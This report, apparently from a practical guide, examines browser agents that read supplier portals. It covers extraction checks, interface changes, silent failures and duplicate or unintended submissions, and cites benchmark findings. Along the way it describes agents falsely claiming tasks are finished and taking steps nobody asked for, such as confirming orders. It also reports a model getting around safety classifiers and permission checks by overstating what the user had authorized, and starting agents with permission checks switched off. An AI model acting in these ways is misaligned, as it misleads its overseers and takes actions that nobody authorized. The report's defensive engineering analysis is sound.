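The exam does not test portals, since each question needs only a single reply, with no browser and no table to fill in. Kelly and colleagues also built the questions from ones that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the scores do not estimate how often a model misreads an ordinary price. The scores still suggest that a successful trial run is weak evidence that the agent will succeed every day, and they are one more reason not to rely mainly on screenshots.

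### Checks that need no second model

An ordinary program can catch many extraction errors with fixed rules.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Row count against the total the portal displays | Unread pages, rows that never loaded | Saved filter, wrong customer account |
| Control total: the line amounts must add up to the order total | Misread amount, missing order line | Errors that cancel out, wrong dates, orders missing altogether |
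| Type and range rules | Text in a quantity field, a price 100 times the last one | Any plausible wrong value |
| Comparison with the distributor's purchase order | Wrong price, quantity or currency, missing order | Wrong status, errors in orders the distributor did not place |

The program should count distinct combinations of order and line number, because a duplicated row can hide a missing one in a simple row count. If a saved filter hides 87 of 137 orders, the portal may display a total of 50, and the count will match even though orders are missing. The agent should therefore clear all filters before it starts. It should also record the customer name from the page with every row.

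Control totals can resolve a digit that is hard to read. In one Treasury question, a faint 8 looked like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave the wrong figure. Three separate calculations from other numbers on the page showed it was an 8. But agents don't always act on such a check. Tambi and colleagues found that in 30 failed replies, the agent's own check had pointed to the right answer, yet the agent reported the printed figure anyway. The distributor should leave the arithmetic to a program that holds back any order whose numbers are inconsistent.

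The same approach catches a price per hundred that the agent has recorded as a price per item. *JobBench* (2026) includes an order-entry task in which the agent checks that the total equals units times price. The distributor would check that quantity × price ÷ price unit = net amount, which requires two more fields, the price unit and the net amount. If the agent recorded a price unit of 1 for the cable clips, the check would fail because the formula would give 2,950, while the portal shows 29.50.

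Date rules work better on a whole column than on single values. 05/11 is valid in either order, but if another date in the column is 23/11, the day must come first. A short list may contain no such date, so it is safer to set the format for each portal in advance.

The purchase order is the best record to compare with data scraped from a manufacturer's portal, because the distributor wrote it. The comparison also reveals missing rows, since every open purchase order should have a matching row in the scraped table. It is less useful for delivery dates, because the distributor visits the portal to learn whether they have changed. In customers' portals, new orders start with the customer, and the distributor may have no record to compare them with. The agent should not see the purchase order while it reads the portal, or it may copy the expected price into a field it could not read.

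### Using a second model as a reviewer

A second model could read the fields that rules can't judge, but it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

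*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often models fail on the same forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors was 0.68 for runs of the same model and 0.40 for different models, where 0 would mean that the errors were independent and 1 that the models always failed together.

If two models each get a share *e* of the fields wrong and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong on a share *e*² + ρ*e*(1 − *e*). For the distributor, *e* is 0.5% and the first model makes 24 errors a day. Of those 24 fields, the second model would also get about 0.1 wrong if the errors were independent, about 10 if the correlation were 0.40, and about 16 if it were 0.68. These correlations come from forecasting, so they may not hold for reading tables. A comparison would still flag a field if the two models gave different wrong values.

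The Treasury test is closer to the distributor's task, and agents often made the same mistakes there too. For 62% of the wrong numbers, at least one other agent gave the same answer. The most common answer was wrong on 20 of the 70 questions, so a majority vote would have solved at most 50, even though 68 had at least one correct attempt. Rerunning the same agent doesn't reliably expose errors either, because in 72 of the 700 agent-question pairs, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

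*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that such agreement need not mean that models share a hidden weakness, because many models will fail on questions that are simply harder. This is a fair objection to claims about how similar models are, but a reviewer that fails on the hardest fields is still unreliable where the distributor needs it most.

The second model should read the page without seeing the first model's answers, and a program should compare the two results. Asking a model to judge whether two values match is risky. When Tambi and colleagues used a model as a judge and gave it the correct answers, it still accepted 32 wrong ones, most of them off by a single digit.

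It also helps to give the second model different input, such as a screenshot if the first used the accessibility tree. The second model should also open the order list itself. If it checks only the page that the first model read, it can confirm all 50 rows and still miss the other 87 orders.

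## What happens when a portal's interface changes

An agent can handle many interface changes that would break a script, because it can look for a label instead of a fixed position. Other changes cause it to misread the page, often without an error message.

### Moving one column

Suppose a script's selector reads the net price from the fourth column of the order table. The distributor pays 14.75 per hundred cable clips, and the list price is 19.90 (both figures are invented). Two small redesigns break the selector in different ways.

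| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | What the selector returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Part number | Quantity | Unit | Net price | – | 14.75 |
| Operator removes the unit | Part number | Quantity | Net price | – | – | Nothing, and the script stops |
| Operator adds the list price | Part number | Quantity | Unit | List price | Net price | 19.90, and the script continues |

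An agent that stops is a nuisance, but somebody will notice the same morning. Reading the list price by mistake causes no error, because it is a plausible number with two decimals. A format check would miss the mistake for the same reason, but checking the order total against the portal would catch it, since 200 clips would come to 39.80 instead of 29.50.

A selector can search the page structure for a name the developers gave the element, such as `net-price`, instead of counting columns. This still works if a column moves, but it fails if a developer renames the element. The failure is usually visible because the search finds nothing.

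### Why recorded scripts break

The best counts of such failures come from software testing, where developers record a series of clicks and entries in their own web application and replay it on each new version. In *Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi (2016) ran recorded tests on 453 versions of eight open-source applications, repairing each broken test before moving on to the next version. The results, also published in a paper with Rothermel and Tonella, cover 1,065 breakages.

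| Cause of the breakage | Share |
|---|---|
| Selector used an element's attribute, such as its ID or name | 44.5% |
| Selector used the element's place in the page structure | 12.3% |
| Selector used a position number | 10.9% |
| Selector used the element's visible text | 5.9% |
| Values, such as a new required field or a missing menu option | 15.2% |
| Pop-ups that appeared or disappeared | 5.0% |
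| Page reloads | 3.6% |
| Session time limits | 2.6% |

Selectors caused 73.6% of all breakages. Of the applications, Dolibarr is the closest to a supplier portal, because businesses use it to manage their resources and customers. Selectors caused 82 of its 110 breakages, almost the same share.

An agent that looks for visible labels might have avoided many of the 67.7% of breakages in which the selector relied on an attribute or a position. The 67.7% figure is an upper limit, because in some cases the element had disappeared. A new required field would also have stopped an agent, unless it had the information to fill it in.

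The counts are weak evidence of how often scripts fail silently. *WATERFALL* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Stocco, 2016) defines a breakage as a change that makes the test halt, so a test that used the wrong element but ran to the end would not count. Hammoudi's thesis describes a script that comes close to this. In a car registration form, the script selects "Male" by its position number. If the developers delete the name field above it, everything below that field moves up one place and the script selects "Female". It halts only several steps later, when a warning about the missing name fails to appear. A form without that warning could have accepted the wrong answer.

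### Changes that defeat an agent

An agent that looks for the heading "Net price" would read 14.75 in all three versions of the order table. But if the operator replaces "Net price" with "Unit price" and adds a "Customer price" column, the model has to infer which price the distributor pays, and its answer may change from one morning to the next.

A new screen between the login and the order list can also cause problems. If users must accept new terms to continue, the agent may accept them on the distributor's behalf. If users must choose a branch, the agent may pick the wrong one and copy a genuine list of another branch's orders.

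A changed default can hide orders just as a saved filter can, even though every label stays the same. An order list that used to show all open orders by default might now show only those from the last 30 days. The agent would then miss the older orders, which are probably the late ones.

A control can also look the same but work differently. For example, a click that used to open an order might now only select it for export, so the user has to double-click to see the order lines. If the agent still clicks once, the row changes colour but the order lines don't appear.

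### Tests with deliberate changes

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this last kind of change and several others. They generated ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a calendar, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted every task on the normal site and on six altered versions. Each model received screenshots and the page structure.

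The changes affected three stages of the agents' work: perceiving the page, choosing an action and carrying it out. Scripts scored the agents on checkpoints within each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field.

| Stage | Alteration | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|---|
| – | None | 54% |
| Perception | Clutter and decoy elements in the page structure | 50% |
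| Perception | Text resized, rotated or moved | 46% |
| Execution | Actions fail at random, with a 35% chance | 46% |
| Execution | Pop-ups interrupt the task | 43% |
| Choice of action | Some clicks must be double clicks, and the page explains this | 31% |
| Choice of action | Some clicks must be double clicks, without explanation | 26% |

The double-click rule did far more harm than any change in appearance. The average fell by 23 points even when the page explained the rule. Human testers passed every checkpoint in all seven versions, so the tasks were still possible.

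When a click did nothing, the agents often repeated it. On the sites with double clicks, about 96% of runs contained the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% on the normal sites. One agent repeated an action 92 times. Agents also declared success up to 5.3 times as often as they achieved it, so they would have reported many of these failures as successes.

Double clicks are rare on websites, so this is a severe test. The sites were also simpler than a real portal, and the models date from 2025. But the distributor could plausibly see the same pattern, because models are trained on far more pages where one click opens an item than pages where it doesn't.

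In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents built on newer models, one on Claude Opus 4.8 and the others on GPT-5.5. The agents attempted 207 tasks on copies of real websites and in Android apps. The researchers then added 42 kinds of everyday interference, such as cookie banners, tiny text, slow loading and misleading titles.

All seven agents solved fewer tasks with the interference. Among the five that worked on websites, the number of solved tasks fell by between 14% and 43%. The best of them dropped from solving 85.6% of its tasks to 71.4%. The two phone agents both solved 40.0% of their tasks under normal conditions, but one fell to 25.7% and the other to 8.6%, so an agent's score under normal conditions is a poor guide to how it handles interference.

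Timing problems, such as delays and interruptions, reduced the number of solved tasks by 35%. Ambiguous or contradictory content reduced it by 27%, controls that responded unexpectedly by 23%, and changes in appearance by 16%. Bai and colleagues also found that changes in appearance did the least harm. The distributor should therefore worry less about new colours and fonts than about a portal that has become slow or whose buttons work differently.

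There is little evidence that the problem has gone away in newer models. Bai and colleagues' agents lost about 16% of their score when text was resized or moved, the same relative loss that Wu and colleagues found for changes in appearance. The tasks and scoring differ, so the comparison is rough, and neither team tested the models released since.

Wu and colleagues' scores are also generous for a job that runs once each morning. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, so a score of 71.4% is compatible with a single-attempt success rate anywhere from 24% to 71%. On the other hand, the agents had only ten steps per task, and a portal is unlikely to have as many advertisements and fake search bars as the consumer sites in the test.

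The interference made agents less safe as well as less successful. The share of runs in which the Claude agent avoided unsafe actions fell from 98.6% to 78.6%. Some of the interference was deliberately deceptive, so this drop probably overstates the danger from an ordinary redesign.

### Changing one control at a time

A redesign usually changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a failure. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) provides a way to isolate a single control. It has 65 tasks on six imitation Russian-language sites, including a marketplace, a railway ticket office and a document store. Twenty-five of the tasks also have variants, 87 in total, with the same instructions and success conditions as the originals.

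Eighty-two variants each differ from the original in exactly one way. Twelve only switch the site to a dark theme, and the other 70 change a control. On the railway site, for example, one variant replaces the pop-up calendar with a field where the user has to type the date in the right format. The site's event log, not the agent's own report, is used to check whether the agent chose the correct date.

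This design gives a simple measure of how sensitive an agent is to a control. If *S* is the share of tasks it completes, the sensitivity is

Δ = *S*(original tasks) − *S*(their variants).

An agent that completes 80% of the originals and 60% of the variants has a Δ of 20 percentage points. The benchmark is a good way to test portal changes, but Emelyanov and colleagues published only combined scores for originals and variants, so nobody can use their results to calculate Δ and see how much a changed control matters.

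In the combined scores, GPT-5.6-luna completed between 59% and 80% of the 152 tasks, depending on the software that connected it to the browser. An update to that software from the agent's vendor could therefore change the distributor's results even if the portal and the model stay the same.

### Network and server faults

A portal can also fail temporarily without a redesign. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between agents and websites to delay pages or replace them with error messages. They used three existing sets of tasks and an older model, GPT-4o.

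On WebArena, a set of imitation websites, the agent completed 12.4% of tasks under normal conditions, 5.3% with server errors, and 3.7% with network errors. It often gave up after about three steps, although reloading the page would have helped.

Kara and colleagues then added an instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error. With network errors, this raised the success rate from 3.7% to 7.1% on WebArena and from 2% to 41% on WebVoyager, which uses live websites and has a normal success rate of 42%. On a third set, REAL, the instruction did not help with network errors, and the success rate went from 4.5% to 3.6%.

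Newer models may recover from errors better, but the distributor doesn't need to rely on the model to do it. An ordinary program can recognize an error code, wait and reload the page. It should reload automatically only after a read action, because reloading after a submission may send the order again.

### What silent breaks cost

The number of breaks matters less than how many are silent and how long they last. Assume that each of the 12 portals makes four changes a year that break the distributor's script. That gives 48 breaks. If a quarter are silent, 12 of them produce bad data without stopping the script. If each lasts three working days before someone notices, the distributor has

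12 × 3 = 36 portal-days of bad data a year.

Across 12 portals and 250 working days a year, 36 breaks would affect 1.2% of the 3,000 portal-days. If each break affected one column of 50 lines, there would be 1,800 wrong values a year.

An agent can break less often and still produce more bad data. Suppose it survives two thirds of the changes, which leaves 16 breaks. If half of those are silent and each lasts five days, the agent produces 8 × 5 = 40 portal-days of bad data. These inputs are all assumptions, and the distributor would need its own record of breaks to replace them. But the example shows why a vendor's claim that its agent "adapts to changes" is incomplete without the number of changes the agent got wrong.

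### Noticing a change on the first day

Researchers worked on silent breaks long before language models could use a browser. They called a program that extracts data from a particular website a "wrapper" and called checking its output "wrapper verification". In 1999, Kushmerick described each field by overall features, such as its number of words and density of digits. *Wrapper Maintenance* (Lerman, Minton and Knoblock, 2003) added patterns for how a value begins. A street address, for example, usually starts with a number followed by a capitalized word.

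Their program learned these features from output that was known to be correct. It then repeated the same searches every 7 to 10 days and compared the new output with the old. For each feature *i*, let *eᵢ* be the value expected from the old output and *tᵢ* the value in the new one. The program calculated

*q* = Σ (*tᵢ* − *eᵢ*)² / *eᵢ*

and raised an alarm if *q* was too large to be a matter of chance.

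Suppose a wrapper has always returned 50 prices with two decimals, and after a redesign it returns 50 dates. For the feature "looks like a price", *e* is 50 and *t* is 0, which adds 50 to *q*. This exceeds the strict threshold Lerman and colleagues used, which would be about 18.5 for five features, so the program would raise an alarm. But if the wrapper returned list prices instead of net prices, this feature would add nothing, because both have the same form.

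Lerman and colleagues monitored 27 wrappers for ten months. One extracted part numbers, manufacturers, prices and statuses, data similar to the distributor's. Across 438 comparisons, their program detected 35 of 37 changes and raised 13 false alarms. One false alarm occurred because more share prices had risen that day than on the day the program learned from. At the same rate, daily checks of 12 portals would produce nearly 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. A small firm could manage that if each takes a few minutes to dismiss.

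Test records can catch the mix-up between net and list prices. In each portal, the distributor picks a few closed orders, whose values should never change, and saves the correct contents of all eight fields. Each morning the agent reads these orders first, without access to the saved values, and a program compares its readings with them. If anything differs, the program holds back the data from that portal until a person has looked at it. Five test lines per portal would add 60 lines to the daily 600.

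Test records should contain values that reveal misread fields. If a part's net price equals its list price, the agent can read the wrong column and still pass the test. Dates with a day above 12 will expose a swapped day and month. The records should also include unusual cases, such as a partly delivered order, because the portal may display them differently.

Closed orders may have a different page from open ones, though, and a search by order number may bypass a changed default filter. The distributor should therefore also compare the portal's pages with those from the day before. Comparing them in full would raise an alarm every day, because the orders change. Lerman and colleagues solved a similar problem by looking for sequences of text and page code that appear exactly once on every page from the same source, which gave them the template without the data. The program could save the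 portal's column headings, button labels and filter settings each day and report any changes.

A button that looks the same but works differently won't show up in a comparison of templates, but it may change how many steps the agent takes. In Bai and colleagues' test, the average rose from 62 steps on the normal sites to 91 on those with unexplained double clicks. In Kara and colleagues' test on WebArena, network errors reduced the average from 12.6 steps to 3.2. If an agent that usually needs 40 steps on a portal takes 90 or 10, someone should check its work even if it reports success.

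These checks cover only what the agent reads. The distributor can't safely test the "Submit" button the same way, because submitting a test order on a live portal places a real order.

### Automatic repair

Once a program detects a broken selector, it can try to find a new one. The survey *Web Data Extraction, Applications and Techniques* (2012) explains that people originally repaired wrappers by hand, which became impractical as the number of pages grew. In the automatic system it describes, extraction continues if the repair succeeds; otherwise, the system issues a warning.

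Lerman and colleagues' repair program used the patterns it had learned to find likely prices, addresses and other data in the redesigned page, then learned new extraction rules from these examples. On ten websites, 90% of the values it extracted after the repair were correct, and it found 80% of the values it should have found. These results were impressive for their time, but a purchasing department can't rely on a price list in which one value in ten is wrong.

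A later tool, WATER, repairs recorded tests by comparing the old and new versions of a page. If a button's name has changed but its other attributes haven't, WATER suggests the renamed button. It tries each candidate and keeps those that allow the test to run. Hammoudi and colleagues improved on this with WATERFALL, which applies WATER to each minor version in turn instead of comparing major releases directly. This increased the number of correct repairs by 209%, because there were fewer changes at each step. The distributor can't see a portal's unpublished versions, but it can save the page structure every day to keep the differences small.

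Hammoudi and colleagues warn that a repaired test may run to the end but no longer do what its author intended, so they inspected the repaired tests by hand before counting them as correct. A company that repairs its scripts overnight has no such inspection unless it adds one.

Automatic repair can turn a visible stop into a silent failure. A script might stop because the net price is no longer in the fourth column. A repair program might then look for another column of numbers with two decimals, find the list price and restart the script, which would send the wrong prices to the accounting system without an error message. In the example with 48 breaks, 36 were visible and 12 were silent. If automatic repair gets a quarter of the visible ones wrong, it adds nine silent breaks. At three days each, the total rises from 36 to 63 portal-days of bad data, even though the script now rarely stops.

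The same can happen if the distributor runs a script each morning and uses a language model to find a new selector when the script fails. The model will probably choose better than a program that only compares attributes, but it may also pick a column that only looks right. Either of two tests would catch a selector that reads list prices instead of net prices. Before the new selector goes into use, it should have to reproduce the saved values of the test records and return the same net prices as the day before for nearly all orders still open.

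An agent that rereads the page each day in effect repairs its own selectors, usually without recording the change. It should therefore save the heading from which it took each field. If it took the net price from "Net price" yesterday and from "Customer price" today, a program can hold the data until an employee checks whether the two mean the same thing.

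## Unintended, repeated and irreversible submissions

The distributor's agent mostly reads, but it uses the same buttons and forms that a clerk uses to accept orders and bill customers. It can therefore change something in a portal when it should only read. It can also make the same submission twice, or report a submission that the portal never stored.

### How a reading task ends in a write action

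Some portals record which items a user has viewed. If the agent opens a customer's message to copy a new delivery date, the portal marks the message as read. A clerk who later checks only unread messages may never see it, while the customer may assume that the distributor has noted the change.

A single button can also both display an order and accept it. For example, clicking "Open order" might show the order lines and also notify the customer that the distributor has acknowledged the order. Forms that save automatically also pose a risk. If the price unit appears only on the page for editing the order, an agent that goes there to read it might type into the wrong field. The portal may store the entry within seconds, even though the agent never clicked "Save".

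HTTP, the standard browsers and websites use to communicate, has a convention that should prevent some unintended submissions. Browsers retrieve pages with GET requests, which are not supposed to change anything, and usually send changes as POST requests. But a portal can ignore the convention and accept an order when someone opens a link. Many portals also use POST for harmless searches. Blocking every POST request while an agent is only supposed to be reading would therefore stop some searches and still let some changes through.

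The distributor can use a more precise filter because its agent visits the same 12 portals every day. An employee does the reading task once in each portal while a program records the browser's requests. The employee then checks that nothing in the portal has changed. After that, the program allows only the kinds of requests it recorded and holds the rest. Some portals send every request to one address and put the action in the request's contents, so the program has to inspect the contents too. A portal redesign will sometimes cause the filter to hold requests the agent needs, but the agent then stops visibly.

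### Steps nobody asked for

Sometimes the agent adds a step that its task didn't include, even though the portal works as expected. Suppose its task is to copy all open orders with their delivery dates, and the portal displays a banner that three orders await confirmation. Those three have no delivery date yet, so the agent may treat confirming them as part of its task. An attacker could plant such a banner, but a genuine one can cause the same mistake.

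Shayegani and colleagues (2025), in *Just Do It!?*, use the term "blind goal-directedness" for the underlying tendency of agents to pursue a task whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 computer tasks that should have made an agent hesitate, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or contradictory. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, showed the tendency in 80.8% of cases on average. Extra instructions reduced it but did not eliminate it. Because the tasks were designed to provoke this behavior, the figure is not an estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

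*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on business software closer to a supplier portal. Its 375 tasks use the code-hosting system GitLab, an online shop's back office and the customer management system SuiteCRM. Each task has rules, such as asking before deleting a customer record, not inventing a bank account when filing expenses, and stopping when a maintenance notice appears.

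The usual score, the completion rate, is the share of tasks the agent completes. Levy and colleagues added "completion under policy", which counts a completed task only if the agent broke no rule:

CuP = (1/*T*) Σ *Cₜ* × **1**[*Vₜ* = 0]

Here *T* is the number of tasks, *Cₜ* is 1 if the agent completed task *t* and 0 if not, and *Vₜ* is the number of violations on that task. The last term is 1 if *Vₜ* is 0, and 0 otherwise.

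Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. Most violations (70%) concerned rules about asking for consent or not improvising. The share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 18.2% when one rule applied to 7.1% when five or more did. A long list of prohibitions in the agent's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for a filter outside the model.

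A small gap between the two scores can mean that an agent rarely got far enough in its tasks for a rule to apply, rather than that it was careful. Levy and colleagues give this explanation for WebVoyager, which completed 12.8% of tasks and 10.3% under policy. Current models complete far more tasks than GPT-4o did, which gives them more opportunities to break a rule.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. Its September announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), described the new model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions" or to exceed its limits. The company tests for such behavior with an automated audit, which had roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic also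 extended its testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents.

"Much less likely" compares the model with other models, so the distributor can't use it to estimate how many orders the agent will confirm by mistake. The model's safety report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but a wrongly confirmed order is a much smaller and more ordinary harm.

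Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that in tests Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, make up inputs or falsely claim that it had finished. But when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of the model, it found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it started further agents with their permission checks switched off. The model did these things while trying to finish the user's task, in less than 0.01% of the monitored replies.

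If the distributor's agent takes 40 steps on each of 12 portals, it produces 480 replies a morning and 120,000 in 250 working days. At a rate of 0.01%, that would be 12 such incidents a year, or about one a month. This estimate is rough, because the work that Anthropic monitored may have little in common with reading order lists. A problem this rare could easily fail to appear in a trial of a few weeks.

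### Which mistakes can be undone

How much an unwanted write action matters depends largely on whether anyone can reverse it, and who has to agree.

| Mistake | How to undo it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed filter, item added to a basket | Change it back | Nothing, if somebody notices before the next import or checkout |
| Message marked as read | Mark it as unread, if the portal allows it | A read receipt the sender has seen |
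| Invoice submitted twice | Cancel one, or issue a credit note | Extra entries in both companies' books, or a double payment |
| Order confirmed or goods ordered | Ask the other company to release the distributor | A fee, or goods nobody needs |
| Bank details changed | Change them back | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Wrong price offered in a bid | Withdraw the bid, if the rules allow it | A price the buyer has seen |

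The remedies available for an unwanted submission often depend on how soon someone notices it. A manufacturer may cancel an order without charge at nine in the morning but not after the truck has left. The distributor should therefore review the agent's write actions the same morning, even if it checks the scraped data less often.

An agent could avoid many of these mistakes if it could tell before a click what the click would do. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, tested this ability with 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Trained annotators sorted the actions into three classes:

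- **Safe** actions have no lasting effect, such as following a link or typing a review without submitting it.
- **Low-risk** actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
- **High-risk** actions have significant or irreversible effects, such as sending an email or deleting an account.

The annotators could not always tell the classes apart by looking at the page. When they were unsure, they carried out the action and corrected the label afterwards. An action's class also depends on the website. For example, typing without submitting is not safe on a portal that saves forms automatically.

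The models in the test, which included GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, predicted the right class less than 60% of the time and recognized fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Training a small model on the labelled examples raised its accuracy from 37% to 80%, and the share of high-risk actions it caught from 20% to 76%. It did worse on kinds of websites it had not been trained on, and supplier portals could well be one of these. Newer general models may do better, but Zheng and colleagues argue that even 95% would be too low for financial transactions, because one risky action in 20 would get through.

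For the distributor, the missed actions would probably be concentrated on a few portals, because the agent meets the same "Submit invoice" buttons every day and a model that misjudges a button once is likely to misjudge it again. If a model caught 76% of such buttons, it might get nine of the 12 portals right and let every invoice through on the other three. With so few portals, an employee can list the safe buttons by hand once and have a program hold any click on a button that is not listed. A model's prediction is more useful as a first opinion on a new button, before a person looks at it.

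### A duplicate invoice

Suppose the distributor also has the agent upload its invoices to customers' portals, 200 a day. The agent fills in the form for invoice 1041 and clicks "Submit". The page loads for a minute, then displays a timeout error. The error page looks the same whether the request never reached the portal or the portal stored the invoice and only the reply was lost.

An agent that simply tries again will create a duplicate in the second case. If 1% of submissions time out and the portal has already stored 60% of those, the number of duplicates is

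200 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 1.2 a day,

or 300 in a year of 250 working days. If the agent never tries again, it creates no duplicates, but the other 40% of the timed-out invoices never reach the customer. That is 0.8 invoices a day, or 200 a year, for which the distributor may not get paid until somebody notices.

Browsers usually warn before a reload resubmits a form, but an agent trying to get past an error page may click "Continue". Bai and colleagues found that agents often repeat actions even on unaltered websites, so duplicates also occur without a timeout. If the agent crashes after 120 of the 200 invoices and someone restarts the job from the top, it sends those 120 again, as many duplicates as timeouts would cause in 100 days.

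The cleanest solution is to make the submission idempotent, so that sending it several times has the same effect as sending it once. Some write actions already are, such as setting a delivery date to 12 March. Clicking "add 10" is not, because a second click adds another 10. Many APIs make other operations idempotent with a key, a unique code that the sender attaches to the request. If a second request arrives with the same key, the system returns the first result instead of repeating the operation.

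A web form rarely has a field for such a key, but an invoice number can do the same job if the portal rejects a number it has already received from that supplier. The number has to come from the distributor's accounting system and stay the same on every attempt. If the agent makes up numbers, the portal can't recognize the repeat. An agent might also respond to the message "invoice number already exists" by changing 1041 to 1041-A, which would defeat the protection, so the program that controls the agent should lock that field.

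If the portal accepts repeated numbers, the distributor has to rely on a read-back check, in which the agent opens the record again to see what the portal stored. An ordinary program should keep track of the process:

1. Before the submission, the program records the invoice number, customer and amount with the status "sending".
2. After a timeout, the agent searches the portal for the invoice number.
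3. If the invoice is there, the program compares the stored fields with its own record and changes the status to "stored".
4. If the invoice is missing, the agent waits a few minutes and searches again, because some portals display new records late.
5. Only if it is still missing does the agent submit it again, with the same number.

The record also makes restarts safe. The program skips every invoice marked "stored" and first searches the portal for any marked "sending". It must also prevent a second run from starting before the first has finished, since both could find the same invoice missing and submit it.

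A search can still miss an invoice that the portal has stored but doesn't yet display. The table is based on the assumptions that this happens for 5% of the stored invoices and that the portal accepts every repeat submission.

| Response to a timeout | Duplicates per year | Missing invoices per year |
|---|---|---|
| Submit again at once | 300 | 0 |
| Never submit again | 0 | 200 |
| Search first, then submit again if missing | 15 | 0 |
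| Submit again, and the portal rejects repeated numbers | 0 | 0 |

Some write actions have neither a unique reference nor a record that the agent can reopen. A portal might process orders overnight and show nothing until the next day, or offer a contact form that leaves no trace in the account. An order with the same part and quantity doesn't prove that the agent's submission went through, because the distributor may have had good reason to order the same cable twice in one day. For such actions, the agent should try once, mark the result as unknown and hand the matter to an employee, who can call the other company. The distributor can allow retries for actions that are harmless to repeat, such as requesting a new catalog.

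### Claimed and confirmed success

A timeout at least shows that something may have gone wrong, but the agent can also be mistaken about a submission that seemed to go normally. In their test on imitation websites that logged what users did, Emelyanov and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent declared a task finished and whether the site's log confirmed it.

| Model and connecting software | Declared finished | Confirmed by the log |
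|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenManus | 100% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna with OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenHands | 46.1% | 57.2% |

The first row is the best confirmed result of the 24 combinations in the test. With OpenManus, GPT-5.6-luna marked every task as finished, so its reports could not identify the 41% that had failed. With OpenHands, the same model marked tasks as finished about as often as it completed them. The reliability of the "finished" message therefore depends heavily on the software around the model.

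In the last row, the agent reported finishing fewer tasks than it had completed according to the log. Of its 87 successful runs, 18 ended without a "finished" message. Some agents that worked only from screenshots had the same problem. Fara-1.5-9B, a small model, completed 63.8% of the tasks but sent no "finished" message for nearly a quarter of those. A program that reruns every task without a "finished" message will repeat work that had succeeded, which could create duplicate invoices.

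Each combination ran only once, and the sites were simpler than real portals, so the exact percentages don't apply to them. But the results are a good reason to do the read-back check after every write action, not only after an error. The "thank you" page doesn't confirm that the invoice was accepted, because the customer's system may reject it an hour later for a missing order number. The agent should reload the invoice list, and a program should compare each stored field with the accounting system. A second check the next morning would catch later rejections.

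This check starts from what the distributor meant to submit, so it can't find an order that the agent confirmed without being asked. To find those orders, the program has to list everything the agent's account has created or changed in the portal since the previous day and match each item with an instruction. Any item without an instruction is an unintended write action. This is much easier if the agent has its own account.

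### Forty steps and twenty days

Even a very reliable agent fails fairly often if a task has many steps. Suppose it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task. The chance that all 40 steps succeed is

0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 82%.

To complete 98% of its tasks, the agent would have to get 99.95% of its steps right. It could also reach about 98% with its existing error rate of 0.5% per step if it noticed and corrected nine out of ten errors, leaving 0.05% uncorrected. Correction works well while the agent is reading, since an agent that opens the wrong order can go back, but it may not work after the agent has confirmed the wrong order. The best place for a check is therefore just before the write action, while every earlier mistake is still harmless.

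The same arithmetic applies from one day to the next. If a task succeeds on 98% of days and the days are independent, the chance that it succeeds on 20 working days in a row is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Researchers call the general form of this measure pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"): the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all *k* attempts, averaged over the tasks. It became known through τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer service agents. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* trials of a task, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose *k* successful trials divided by the number of ways to choose any *k*:

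pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

With 8 successes in 10 trials, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is 56/120, or 47%. Pass@k looks similar but is much more generous, because it counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works, but not a firm whose agent submits an order on every attempt.

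Levy and colleagues found that the agent AWM completed 20% of the tasks while complying with policy in at least one of three attempts, but only 5% in all three. The other two agents completed 3% and 2% in all three.

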